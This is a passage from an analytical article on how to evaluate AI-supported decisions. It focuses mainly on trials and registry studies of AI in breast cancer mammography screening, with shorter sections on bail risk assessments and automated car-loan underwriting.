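| Luminal A and unclassified invasive | 172 / 140 | 32 / 30 | 204 / 170 |
| In situ | 68 / 45 | 7 / 4 | 75 / 49 |
| All | 338 / 262 | 82 / 93 | 420 / 355 |

Among the more aggressive subtypes, AI-supported reading found 21 more cancers at screening and there were 16 fewer interval cancers, so the totals are almost equal. Earlier detection should produce this pattern when tumours grow fast enough to cause symptoms before the next mammogram. The remaining two groups account for 60 of the 65 extra cancers, and interval cancers did not fall in these groups. Slow-growing tumours are the most likely to be harmless, but two years is also too short to see whether they would have caused symptoms, so overdiagnosis and earlier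 detection predict similar figures at this stage. The counts in each row are small enough that chance could have moved them by ten or more.

Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra cancers matter. The AI procedure found no more low-grade in situ cancers than standard reading (3 in each group), and 12 of its 21 extra cancers in the milk ducts were of the highest grade. They concede that the other 9, of intermediate grade, might add to overdiagnosis. Their figures for invasive cancer are less reassuring, because 33 of the 53 extra tumours were grade I, which usually grow slowest.

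The real difference in sensitivity could be much larger or much smaller than the reported 6.7 points, depending on which explanation is right. If all 65 surplus cancers were found early, the standard group has 65 more cancers that nobody has diagnosed, and its sensitivity is 262/420, or 62%, compared with 80.5% with AI. If all 65 were harmless, the AI procedure found 273 of the 355 cancers that mattered, or 77%, compared with 74% for the standard procedure. The real gap is presumably between 3 and 18 points.

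Later screening rounds could help show whether the extra cancers in the AI group were found earlier or were harmless. Lång and colleagues note that a more sensitive test finds many cancers the first time and fewer afterwards, because it has already found the backlog. If the AI led to earlier detection, the standard group should have more cancers than the AI group at the next round. This comparison works only while radiologists read the standard group's images without AI, and according to Lund University, many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported reading. Once the software reads everybody's mammograms, it will find the harmless tumours in the former standard group too, and the totals will converge under either explanation. Counts of advanced cancers and deaths would be more informative, because harmless tumours do not add to them.

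### MRI after a negative mammogram

A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, measured delayed detection in a way that prevents overdiagnosis from making the results look better. Software called AISmartDensity rescored the mammograms of 59,810 women whom Karolinska University Hospital had already cleared. It placed 4,555 of them (7.6%) at high risk of a cancer that the mammogram had not revealed (Gudmundsson 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). Of these, 1,315 were randomly assigned either to be offered an MRI scan in addition to ordinary screening or to continue with ordinary screening only. Salim, Crippa and colleagues published the outcome in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026.

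The researchers followed the women for 27 months and counted a failure of early detection if any of three things happened:

- a doctor diagnosed a cancer between screening rounds
- anyone found an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres
- a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes.

*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 26.1 such failures per 1,000 women who were not offered MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 who were. If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly 17 women and 3 women. Most of the difference came from interval cancers, which were lower by 19.4 per 1,000 in the group offered MRI.

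The second and third criteria include cancers that a count of interval cancers misses, such as a 25-millimetre tumour found at the next routine mammogram. That officially counts as a success of screening, although an earlier scan might have found the tumour at half the size. A tiny harmless tumour that only the MRI reveals does not count, so finding it cannot improve the result. The endpoint also leaves out the harms of scanning, such as false alarms and operations on 6-millimetre tumours that would never have grown.

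The ordinary-screening group also provides a test of the software. High-risk women in this group had 26 failures per 1,000, while women with low scores, whom the researchers did not randomise, had just under 3. Among women whom the hospital had cleared, the software had therefore separated groups whose risk differed about ninefold. This doesn't mean that the radiologists had read badly, because MRI can show tumours that leave no trace on a mammogram. Most interval cancers in the review by Subelack and colleagues had left no such trace.

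The benefit comes from the software's selection and the scan together, in women who agreed to take part. Seven in ten of the high-risk women are not in the randomised comparison, and they may differ from those who are. Gudmundsson reports that the researchers want longer follow-up to see whether fewer women die, and that the software still lacks approval for clinical use. Waiting has already taken years. The trial's first paper appeared in September 2024, and Strand (2026), in *Forskningsrapport Fredrik Strand 2026*, reported submitting the 27-month results only in 2026.

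### A risk score for half the judge's cases

Outside medicine, the reviewer's decision often prevents the outcome, which complicates even a randomised comparison. The best-known example is the Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment. According to Imai and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff calculated the assessment for every case. The judge saw the assessment only if the case number was even, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). The trial assigned cases this way for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, and the researchers tracked missed court dates and new arrests for two years after assignment.

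The assessment rates the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk of a new crime on separate six-point scales, and it has a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. Its nine factors do not include sex or race.

Using preliminary data, Imai and colleagues found that showing the assessment to the judge had little overall effect on her decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. They also found hints that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. In a later analysis of the same trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would generally have been worse than leaving the judge to decide.

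A near-zero effect could arise because the judge disregarded the score, or because it gave her no new information, since the law already required her to weigh the risks of flight and crime. A judge who sees the score in every second case may also learn from it and apply the same reasoning to the others, which would make the two groups similar even if the score had changed her thinking considerably. Assigning each judge to a single condition would prevent this, but a county has few judges, so differences between them would be mixed up with the effect of the score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* examines the influence of such design choices by dividing the Dane County cases among simulated judges and recalculating the effect.

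A raw comparison of new arrests between the two groups is of little use unless the researchers also consider how many people the judge detained. Ben-Michael and colleagues also studied only part of the judge's decision. Their analysis left out monitoring and drug tests, which someone released on a signature bond may still face.

The same research programme has since run the experiment in four Utah counties, where judges decide on release without meeting the arrested person (*Triage Score*, 2026). They log in to an online system and read the charges, the police officer's sworn statement, whatever criminal history they choose to look up and, in some cases, the assessment. The researchers obtained the documents the judges had seen, so an evaluator can come much closer to reconstructing what a judge knew than in a courtroom. There, a judge may also react to a lawyer's argument or to a relative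 in the public seats, and neither leaves a usable record. Utah is therefore the better place to study judges' reasoning, though its results may not carry over to courts with live hearings.

### Car loans with and without an underwriter

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a trial in which a car lender's applications went at random either to human underwriters, the employees who judge applications and set terms, or to a fully automated system. The working paper (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) gives the sample as 140,000 applications. Loans from the automated system earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than the underwriters' loans. Both figures are relative, so if 10% of the underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the automated system's would have.

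The human reviewers matched the automated system on simple, low-risk loans but fell behind as loans became more complex. Indarte (2021), an economist at the Wharton School who discussed the paper at a conference, also noted that the humans did worst where manipulating an application offered the most gain. Either poor judgement or poor incentives would produce that result. A lender could fix poor incentives by changing how it pays its staff, without buying software.

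Follow-up in this trial is measured by the age of the loan. The supplement by Jansen, Shams and Nguyen charts defaults for each month after the loan was made and compares them with a prediction based on the lender's records going back to January 1997. A car loan can run for five years or more, and any profit figure calculated before the last instalment includes an estimate of future defaults. A comparison made too soon would favour the underwriter whose loans default later.

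Random assignment does not remove the selective-labels problem here, because only granted loans can default. Suppose the humans and the machine each receive 1,000 applications. The humans grant 600 loans, of which 60 default, and the machine grants 500, of which 40 default. The machine's default rate is lower, 8% against 10%, but it has also refused 100 more people. If the two groups of applicants are alike and the machine refused only the riskiest people the humans accepted, 80 of those 100 would have repaid. Comparing total profit per application would account for these refusals, as long as the evaluator cares about the lender's profit.

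### Procedures and people

Each of these trials tests a complete way of working. In MASAI, the AI group differed from the standard group in the number of readers, the scores on the screen, the marks on the images and the instruction about the top 1%. Any of these differences could explain the extra cancers detected. MASAI had no group in which two radiologists both used the software, and none in which the software decided alone. Dane County had no group with the algorithm alone. The car-loan trial had no group in which an underwriter reviewed the machine's proposal, which is the arrangement most organisations use.

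The way people carry out a procedure can also change during a trial. In MASAI, cancer detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher among all 106,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were getting used to the software and learning to trust it as they saw the results for recalled women. The first figure came from an early count, so late-recorded cancers or chance may explain part of the increase. If Hernström and colleagues are right, a hospital that installs the same software should not expect to match the trial's result in its first month.

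MASAI recorded too few interval cancers to reveal much about any one radiologist. Spread evenly over the trial's 16 radiologists, the AI group's 82 interval cancers come to about five each, and many of these tumours were probably invisible at screening. Because of the randomisation, each radiologist read images from both groups, so in principle the same person's results with and without AI can be compared. But with only about five interval cancers in one group and six in the other, that comparison could detect only a very large difference.

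The car-loan trial is unusual in reporting results by person. The supplement shows the median profit of each human underwriter's loans beside the machine's, leaving out anyone with fewer than 50 loans in the sample. At a default rate of 10%, an underwriter with 50 loans would be judged on about five defaults. If managers passed the harder applications to their most experienced staff, the best underwriters could also have the lowest profits.

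## Cancer screening programmes followed through registries

Many screening programmes adopt AI without randomising anyone. Researchers can still follow the women through registries, but they have to find a comparison group. They may use women screened before the programme adopted AI, examinations that radiologists chose to read without the software, or old images that the software scores years after the radiologists' decision. One group may have had more tumours than the other before screening, and registry data cannot correct for that.

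### Copenhagen before and after AI

On 18 November 2021 the screening programme of the Capital Region of Denmark began using Transpara, the program that the MASAI trial tested. Until then two radiologists had read every mammogram. Afterwards one radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two radiologists who could see the software's findings read the rest. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compared 60,751 women screened in the year or so before the change with 58,246 screened in the 11 months after it. Cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, the number of false alarms fell from 1,452 to 950, and radiologists did a third fewer readings.

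The researchers collected biopsy and surgery results until 15 April 2023, 180 days after the last mammogram. That is long enough for a recalled woman to have her biopsy and operation, but few overlooked tumours are diagnosed that quickly, so the researchers could count the cancers that screening found but not the ones it missed.

The women screened with AI had also waited longer. The median time since the previous mammogram was 845 days before the change and 993 days after it, in a programme that aims for two years. Waiting alone raises detection, because tumours accumulate between mammograms. If they become visible at a steady rate, and the previous mammogram caught every visible one, the number waiting to be found is

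P(*g*) = *r* · *s* · (1 − e^(−*g*/*s*))

where *g* is the gap in years, *r* is the number of tumours that become visible each year, and *s* is the average time from becoming visible to causing symptoms. With an illustrative *s* of three years, lengthening the gap from 845 to 993 days increases P by 11%. The detection rate rose by 18%, so on these assumptions the wait would explain more than half of the rise. For tumours that take much longer to cause symptoms, the increase approaches 17.5%, or practically all of it.

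Tumour size counts against this explanation. A longer wait should produce larger tumours, but the share of invasive cancers no bigger than a centimetre rose from 36.6% to 44.9%.

Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, compares women who had waited about equally long between screenings. Among those who had waited 2.33 to 2.66 years, radiologists found 9.6 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.4 without. Vejborg heads the Copenhagen programme and worked on the first report. Her comparison does not settle whether AI caused the difference, because the women who came back early in a period of long waits were probably unusual. The programme had been giving priority to women with a previous breast cancer. In the AI period, detection was also lowest among the women who had waited longest (7.7 per 1,000), although a longer wait gives tumours more time to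 grow and should raise detection.

The size of the drop in recalls depends heavily on the period used for comparison. Radiologists recalled 3.09% of women just before the change and 2.46% after it. But the later figure is almost the same as the 2.5% that Vejborg gives for the previous screening round, from 2018 to 2020.

Her figures also show what the remaining human reader contributed. By the end of 2022 the software had rated 53,438 mammograms as low risk. Radiologists nevertheless recalled 215 of these women, of whom 14 had cancer and 201 were false positives. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the last mammogram, which the radiologists could consult but the software could not. Tumours that both the software and the radiologist missed would appear only later, as interval cancers.

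### Higher sensitivity, same number of interval cancers

Lauritzen later reported two-year outcomes from a before-and-after comparison of 270,974 women, 156,151 of whom were screened with AI. These results come from an abstract with no journal listed, and it is unconfirmed whether they have passed peer review. The first report appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Radiology* in June 2024.

Programme sensitivity was 73.3% with AI and 69.7% before it. The interval cancer ratio, which is interval cancers divided by all known cancers, fell from 30.3% to 26.7%. These are the same result stated twice, because each ratio is 100% minus the sensitivity, and both have a p-value of 0.049. A lower ratio need not mean fewer interval cancers, since it also falls when screening finds more tumours. The number of interval cancers per 1,000 women follows from the published figures:

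Before AI: 6.5 × 0.303 / 0.697 = 2.8

With AI: 7.8 × 0.267 / 0.733 = 2.8

With AI, screening found 1.3 more cancers per 1,000 women than before, while the rate of cancers that surfaced after screening stayed about the same. The whole gain in sensitivity therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening. More of the cancers found with AI were luminal A, which also made up much of the extra cancers in MASAI. The abstract attributes the gain to earlier detection, but, as in MASAI, overdiagnosis would fit the figures equally well. So would a longer wait before the mammogram, which increases the number of tumours that screening can find but has little effect on the number that appear later.

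### When radiologists choose which images to read with AI

The German PRAIM study compared women screened during the same months, so changes over time do not distort the comparison. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023 and analysed 461,818 of them. The software, Vara MG, tagged mammograms it classified as clearly normal. It also showed a "safety net" alert if a radiologist cleared a mammogram it had classified as highly suspicious. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each decided case by case whether to use the AI viewer. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used it.

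Some radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist, read the tagged images in the AI viewer, and then switched to their usual software for the others. The usual software could enlarge all four views at once, which the AI viewer could not do at first, and it made it easier to discuss suspicious cases with colleagues. As a result, the comparison group contained more of the difficult cases. In that group, 47% of examinations had no "normal" tag, compared with 41% in the AI group.

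The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan after learning what the radiologists were doing. For each examination, they estimated the probability *e* that radiologists would use AI, based on who read the images and whether the software had tagged them normal. They then used overlap weighting, which gives AI-supported examinations a weight of 1 − *e* and the others a weight of *e*. If a team used AI for 90 of 100 similar examinations, each of the 90 counts as 0.1 and each of the other 10 as 0.9, so each group has a total weight of 9. After weighting, the detection rates were 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, which is 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

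The raw counts support the direction of this correction. Among examinations without the "normal" tag, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 12.5 without.

The weights cannot correct for reasons that nobody recorded. A radiologist who noticed a shadow in the AI viewer might have switched to the usual software before submitting the report, which would credit any cancer found to the comparison group. To check for remaining bias, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of AI, so the true effect was zero. The average estimated effect was 0.8%, with a range from −9.9% to 11.6%. They conclude that no bias remained, but a range this wide is also consistent with a bias of several per cent.

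Eisemann and colleagues followed the women for at least 200 days because documenting a diagnosis can take months. They left interval cancers for a later analysis, after two to three years. The third year after the last mammogram ended in February 2026, and no interval-cancer result appears to have been published by October. Slow registration may explain some of the delay. Even in Sweden, whose breast cancer register is nearly complete, it takes a year to register 98.5% of diagnoses, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*.

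Without that result, nobody knows whether the extra cancers found in PRAIM would have caused harm. In situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer increased from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

It is not known whether the radiologists were right to reject some of the software's alerts. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They dismissed the other 1,156, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

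Radiologists using the AI viewer may have missed cancers in examinations that the AI tagged "normal". They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on others. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, compared with 25 among 107,164 in the group without AI. At the second rate they would have found about 36. They may have trusted the tag too much, or those who noticed something may have switched viewers before reporting. The counts are small, so the difference could also be due to chance. If radiologists did overlook tumours because of the tag, interval cancers should be more common among women with tagged examinations in the AI group.

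### Three years of follow-up for old English mammograms

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, did not have to wait for outcomes because they used old images for which the radiologists' decisions and the later diagnoses were already on record. They ran Google's mammography software on examinations of 115,973 women from five English screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. England screens every three years, and the researchers allowed 39 months of follow-up because the next appointment is often late.

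The software's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Its specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it cleared, was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. Most of the gap between the first radiologist's sensitivity and the 74% of standard reading in MASAI comes from what Kelly and colleagues counted as a missed cancer. Their 2,001 cancers consisted of 876 that radiologists found at the index screen, 336 interval cancers and 789 found at the next routine screen. Studies with two-year windows usually leave out cancers found at the next screen.

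The published counts make it possible to recalculate sensitivity under three definitions for the same women.

| Cancers counted | Number | Found by the programme | Flagged by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the index screen | 876 | 100% | 91% |
| Plus interval cancers | 1,212 | 72% | 73% |
| Plus cancers found at the next screen | 2,001 | 44% | 54% |

The radiologists score 100% in the first row by construction, because a cancer counts only if they found it. The software looks worse than the programme in that row, equal in the second and better in the third, although the readings are the same throughout, so the choice of definition determines which looks better. The second row is the usual programme sensitivity, and its 72% is close to figures from elsewhere. In Vejborg's older Copenhagen data, from 2014 and 2015, radiologists found 791 cancers and another 327 surfaced within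 two years, a sensitivity of 71%. The figure is also 71% in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, which uses a Swedish research dataset with two-year outcomes.

The third row is hard to interpret because many of the 789 tumours may not have been visible three years earlier. But leaving out later cancers overstates the accuracy of both the radiologists and software tested on the cancers the radiologists found. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Norwegian researchers measured how often software gave a woman with cancer a higher score than a woman without. It did so 98% of the time when they counted only screen-detected cancers and 93% when they included interval cancers.

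Kelly and colleagues found that the software had flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers and 25.1% of the cancers found at the next screen. Flagging women at random at the software's recall rate would have caught about 6.5% of them, so the software clearly picked up some early signs. But it marked the exact location of the cancer in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged, or about one in seven of all interval cancers. Nobody knows whether further tests in 2016 would have confirmed a tumour, because nobody recalled these women on the software's advice.

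The English dataset is also not a natural sample, because the researchers adjusted it. Local databases had missed some interval cancers, so the researchers added known cases at random until each service matched the rate in a national system. They replaced younger women who had no later mammogram with similar women who had one, to confirm that those counted as healthy were healthy. This removed women who had stopped attending, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been unable to attend for social or economic reasons.

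### Agreement with the randomised trials

Detection rose by similar amounts in these studies, with increases of 18% in the first Danish report, 20% in the second and 17.6% in PRAIM. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with software and got increases of 17.7% to 20.2%, depending on how a service settles disagreements. MASAI's increase was larger, at 29%, but its confidence interval includes all of these figures. The studies had different sources of bias (longer waits in Copenhagen, radiologists' choices in PRAIM), so bias is unlikely to have produced the whole increase.

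Other prospective studies found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, lists 4% for a Swedish study in which software replaced one of two radiologists and 13.8% for a Korean study with a single reader. The pooled increase for these two studies and MASAI is 13%, but the reviewers advise against using that figure because the studies addressed different questions.

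The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. MASAI found 12% fewer with AI, which could be chance, and the Danish rate stayed the same. PRAIM has no result for them, and the English researchers could only estimate how many the software might have prevented. False alarms fell by about a third in Copenhagen but not in MASAI. The difference is probably due in part to the high number of recalls in the Danish comparison year.

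Screening equipment also changes over time. Kelly and colleagues tested the software on new patients at two English services from late 2023, without letting it influence their care. With a threshold based on images from 2016, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of the women, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold using only early recall rates, because the cancers that would show whether the new setting was safe had not yet appeared.

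A small Israeli audit shows how a change in the recorded cases can be mistaken for an effect of AI. Sandler Rahat, Friehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*, reported that detection at one hospital rose from 6.2 per 1,000 mammograms in 2019 to 9.3 in 2021, the first year with AI. But about half of the mammograms in those years were diagnostic examinations, which doctors order when they already suspect a problem, and among women of screening age detection fell from 3.2 to 1.8 per 1,000. The share of cancers that screening missed fell from 13% to zero, a drop that Sandler Rahat and colleagues concede may reflect errors in registration.

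## Expert review of cancers that surfaced after screening

A registry can show that a woman had breast cancer a year after a clear mammogram, but not whether the tumour was visible on that mammogram. To find out, a panel of radiologists reopens the old images, usually alongside the diagnostic images and the biopsy report, and looks at the place where the tumour turned up. The panel then puts each interval cancer in one of three classes:

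- "True negative" means that the mammogram shows nothing at that place that would justify a recall.
- "Minimal signs" means that something shows there, but so faintly that a careful radiologist could have cleared it.
- "False negative" means that the sign is obvious and the original radiologists overlooked or misjudged it.

Only a false negative is clearly a miss, because healthy breasts often contain faint shadows and specks, and recalling every woman who has them would lead to many unnecessary tests. Some panels therefore divide minimal signs into "significant" findings, which might have justified a recall, and "non-specific" findings, which would not have.

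Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, classified 429 interval cancers from southern Sweden. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, classified 46 from a Norwegian trial of tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. For *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), at least three radiologists reviewed each of 148 interval cancers from 184,935 mammograms at the University of California, Los Angeles. They separated out technical errors, where the image was at fault, and occult cancers, which a mammogram does not show.

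| Class | Sweden (429) | Norway, tomosynthesis (46) | UCLA (148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | 13% | 17% | 17% |
| Minimal signs | 26% | 41% | 48% |
| True negative or occult | 61% | 41% | 30% |
| Technical error | – | – | 5% |

The American series has the fewest invisible cancers, probably because it includes only cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram. Tumours that start growing after the mammogram seldom surface that soon. In the Norwegian series, 17 of the 19 true negatives surfaced in the second year.

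### Attributing a miss to the software or the radiologist

A false negative shows that a visible tumour got through the screening procedure. If the procedure included software, an evaluator has to answer three further questions to decide who or what failed:

1. Did the version in use that day mark the place where doctors later found the tumour?
2. Did the radiologist see the mark?
3. Did the radiologist dismiss it, and on what grounds?

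The software version matters because updates change individual scores. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara on the same 200 interval cancers. The old version gave its top score to 90 of them and the new one to 89, but 23 cancers had moved up to the top score and 24 had dropped out of it. An evaluator who reran the current software instead of retrieving the original output could therefore blame the wrong party in nearly a quarter of these cases.

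Radiologists may not have seen every mark that the software stored. In the Norwegian tomosynthesis study, Transpara displayed marks only on examinations with scores of 8 or more, the vendor's default threshold. In PRAIM, radiologists could switch to a viewer without the software. An evaluator therefore needs a log of what was on the screen when the radiologist submitted the report.

The panel needs the notes from the original reading to learn why a radiologist cleared a woman. In the Swiss review by Subelack and colleagues, 37 of 119 interval cancers were potentially missed. Radiologists had discussed 23 of those 37 at a joint meeting during the original screening, and had sent 15 women for further tests, including some biopsies, without finding the cancer. So in most of these cases somebody had noticed something, and the error came afterwards. Software that only draws attention to suspicious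 areas would be of limited help with such errors.

With all three answers, the evaluator can reach a verdict.

| Cancer visible to the panel | Software's mark | Original reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right place | Radiologist saw the mark and cleared the woman | Human dismissal |
| Yes | None, or wrong place | Radiologist cleared the woman | Miss by both |
| Yes | None, or wrong place | Radiologist found the cancer, or never read the image | AI miss |
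| No | None, or wrong place | Radiologist cleared the woman | Not visible to either |

In the fictional case, the radiologist saw a marked area in March 2023 and took it for dense tissue. If the lump found in August 2024 grew in that area and a panel finds the sign obvious on the March 2023 images, the panel classifies the case as human dismissal. If the lump was somewhere else, she was right to dismiss the mark, and the classification depends on whether the panel can see the tumour at its true site on those images.

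In MASAI, a single radiologist read each lower-scored mammogram. If that radiologist overlooked a visible tumour that the software had not marked, the table records a miss by both. It does not show that the low score also ruled out a reading by a second radiologist, who might have found the tumour.

Reviews of interval cancers also contain almost no misses by the software alone, because a cancer that the radiologist finds at screening never becomes an interval cancer. Those misses show up only in a series that includes cancers radiologists caught. Researchers at Korea University Anam Hospital ran commercial software on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers. The software failed to mark the right place in 154 of the cancers (14%), according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* Radiologists considered 62%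 of these visible enough to act on. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the 154, which leaves roughly 100 that only the software missed.

### Where the marks were

Most review studies address only where the software placed its mark, because the researchers ran it on stored images years after the reading. These studies show how often software could have helped.

Moshina and colleagues compared each mark with the site of the biopsy. They give most of the counts below, and subtraction supplies the rest.

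| Class | Right place | Wrong place | No mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Minimal signs, significant | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Minimal signs, non-specific | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| True negative | 1 | 6 | 12 | 19 |
| All | 16 | 11 | 19 | 46 |

If the software had been running at the time and the radiologists had still cleared the same women, the radiologists would have dismissed correct software marks in five of the eight false negatives, and the software and radiologists would both have missed the other three. One of those three was a 57-year-old woman whose 2018 images show a mass in the upper outer part of the breast. The software marked a different spot, which scored 43 out of 100, just over the cutoff of 42. Doctors diagnosed an 18-millimetre tumour the next year.

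The software placed only one mark correctly among the 19 true negatives, so it seldom located a tumour where the panel found no sign of one. An earlier Norwegian review, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), suggested that this is less rare. It examined 120 interval cancers to which an older version had given its top score. The mark was in the right place in 93, of which the review panel classed 37 as true negatives. The software may have detected a pattern too subtle for people, or marked a harmless feature near which a tumour later grew. Either way, the mark would have given a radiologist little to act on, and it would be unfair to count her clearing the woman as an error.

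Software can also give a high score to an examination of a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong place. In the UCLA series, the software flagged 90% of the cancers that radiologists had missed through reading errors, but its rate of correct location was only 35% to 68% across the types of visible cancer. An evaluator who looks only at the score for the whole examination would count a flag in the wrong place as a success. Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues avoided this by giving credit only for a mark at the exact site. In their study of 224 interval cancers after tomosynthesis, software made by Lunit located 73, or 32.6%, as reported in RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025). In one woman with cancer in her left breast, the software had marked old surgical changes in the right breast.

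Earlier breast surgery seems to be a particular difficulty for the software. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with earlier breast operations or metal clips from biopsies. The software marked the tumour in 3 of 18 interval cancers, marked another region in 7, and gave the other 8 a low score.

Crediting only marks that exactly match the tumour's location may be a little too strict. Moshina and colleagues point out that a mark in the wrong place could still lead to a recall, and that follow-up tests might then find the tumour elsewhere. Nobody can tell from stored images how often that would happen.

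### Why estimates run from 5% to 78%

A 2026 review led by UCLA radiologists found that software could identify between about 5% and 78% of interval cancers in retrospective studies, according to UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*. UCLA Health attributes the range partly to differences in screening intervals, imaging technology, the way radiologists work and the definition of an interval cancer. But much of the range comes from how the percentage is calculated. Koch and colleagues reviewed cancers from a group of 305, and that group alone can produce almost the whole range.

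| What counts as detected | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mark in the right place | 120 with the top score | 93 (78%) |
| Mark in the right place | all 305 | 93 (30%) |
| Right place, and false negative or significant minimal signs | all 305 | 25 (8%) |
| Right place, and false negative | all 305 | 13 (4%) |

The 78% measures how well the software places its marks on interval cancers that it gave the top score, and excludes the 183 that did not get that score. The 8% is more useful to a screening programme because it counts only tumours that a radiologist could plausibly have recognised after seeing the mark.

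The threshold for a high score matters just as much. Lång and colleagues counted interval cancers that showed at least minimal signs and that the software had marked correctly. These made up 19.3% of all interval cancers when the threshold flagged about one woman in ten, 11.2% when it flagged 4% of women, and 4.7% when it flagged 1%. The 4.7% and Koch's 78% are probably the ends of the review's range, which they closely match.

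All these figures assume that the radiologist would have acted on the mark and that the tests would have found the tumour. AuntMinnie's *AI reduces false-negative rates on screening DBT* quotes Bahl's team as saying that the radiologist "must review and agree with the AI output" for a recall to happen. Even in MASAI, where radiologists had the marks, the fall in interval cancers could have been due to chance.

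### How far to trust the panel

A panel that knows a woman had cancer, and where, will find signs that it would have passed over in routine reading. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably inflated the number of false negatives. Their two radiologists, with 7 and 47 years of experience, looked at the screening images before the diagnostic ones to limit the effect of hindsight, but they knew that every woman whose images they reviewed had developed cancer. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the share of interval cancers that panels attributed to reading errors ranged from 4% to 40%, depending partly on how the panel worked.

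Subelack and colleagues did more to blind their panel. Three radiologists each read the images alone, without diagnostic images, and the researchers mixed 90 normal mammograms with the 242 interval cancers. Even so, about 73% of the women in the set had developed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening, and a radiologist will soon notice how many images look suspicious. The software could process only 119 of the interval cancers because the other images came from incompatible machines.

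Because the diagnostic images were hidden, the panel could not check whether the suspicious area was where the tumour later appeared. In some of the 37 potentially missed cancers, it may have flagged a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. This may be one reason the Swiss share, 31%, is higher than the 13% and 17% of false negatives in the Swedish and Norwegian reviews, although hiding the images should lower it. The Swiss category is also broader, since it includes any case for which the panel would have ordered more tests, and some of those would count as minimal signs in the other reviews.

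Ideally, as the European guidelines ask, the panel first reads the screening images without knowing where the cancer was, commits to a judgment, and then opens the diagnostic images to check whether it picked the right spot. The old images could also be mixed into a radiologist's ordinary worklist, among hundreds of new ones. According to Lång and colleagues, studies that did this classed fewer interval cancers as false negatives than informed panels did.

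Members of the same panel also disagree. In the Swiss review, at least one of the three members was suspicious in 64 of the 119 cases, but after joint discussion the group upheld the suspicion in only 38. If one suspicious member were enough, more than half of the cancers would count as potentially missed instead of about a third. Two radiologists read the original mammograms, and a real pair might have noticed the signs that the group upheld, but most pairs would not have noticed the additional signs counted under the one-member rule. Anyone who uses such a review to assess a radiologist should report how many panel members saw the sign, because that is more informative than the final class.

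Showing the software's marks to the panel may bias it towards agreeing with the software. Koch's panel could see the marks, and all 13 cancers that it classed as false negatives had a mark in the right place. Moshina's panel could not see them, and two of its seven marked false negatives had the mark in the wrong place. The numbers are tiny, and the two studies used different software versions and different kinds of image. Still, a red square around a faint shadow is likely to make the shadow seem more obvious to a radiologist. A panel judging between the software and a colleague should not see the marks until it has classed the case.

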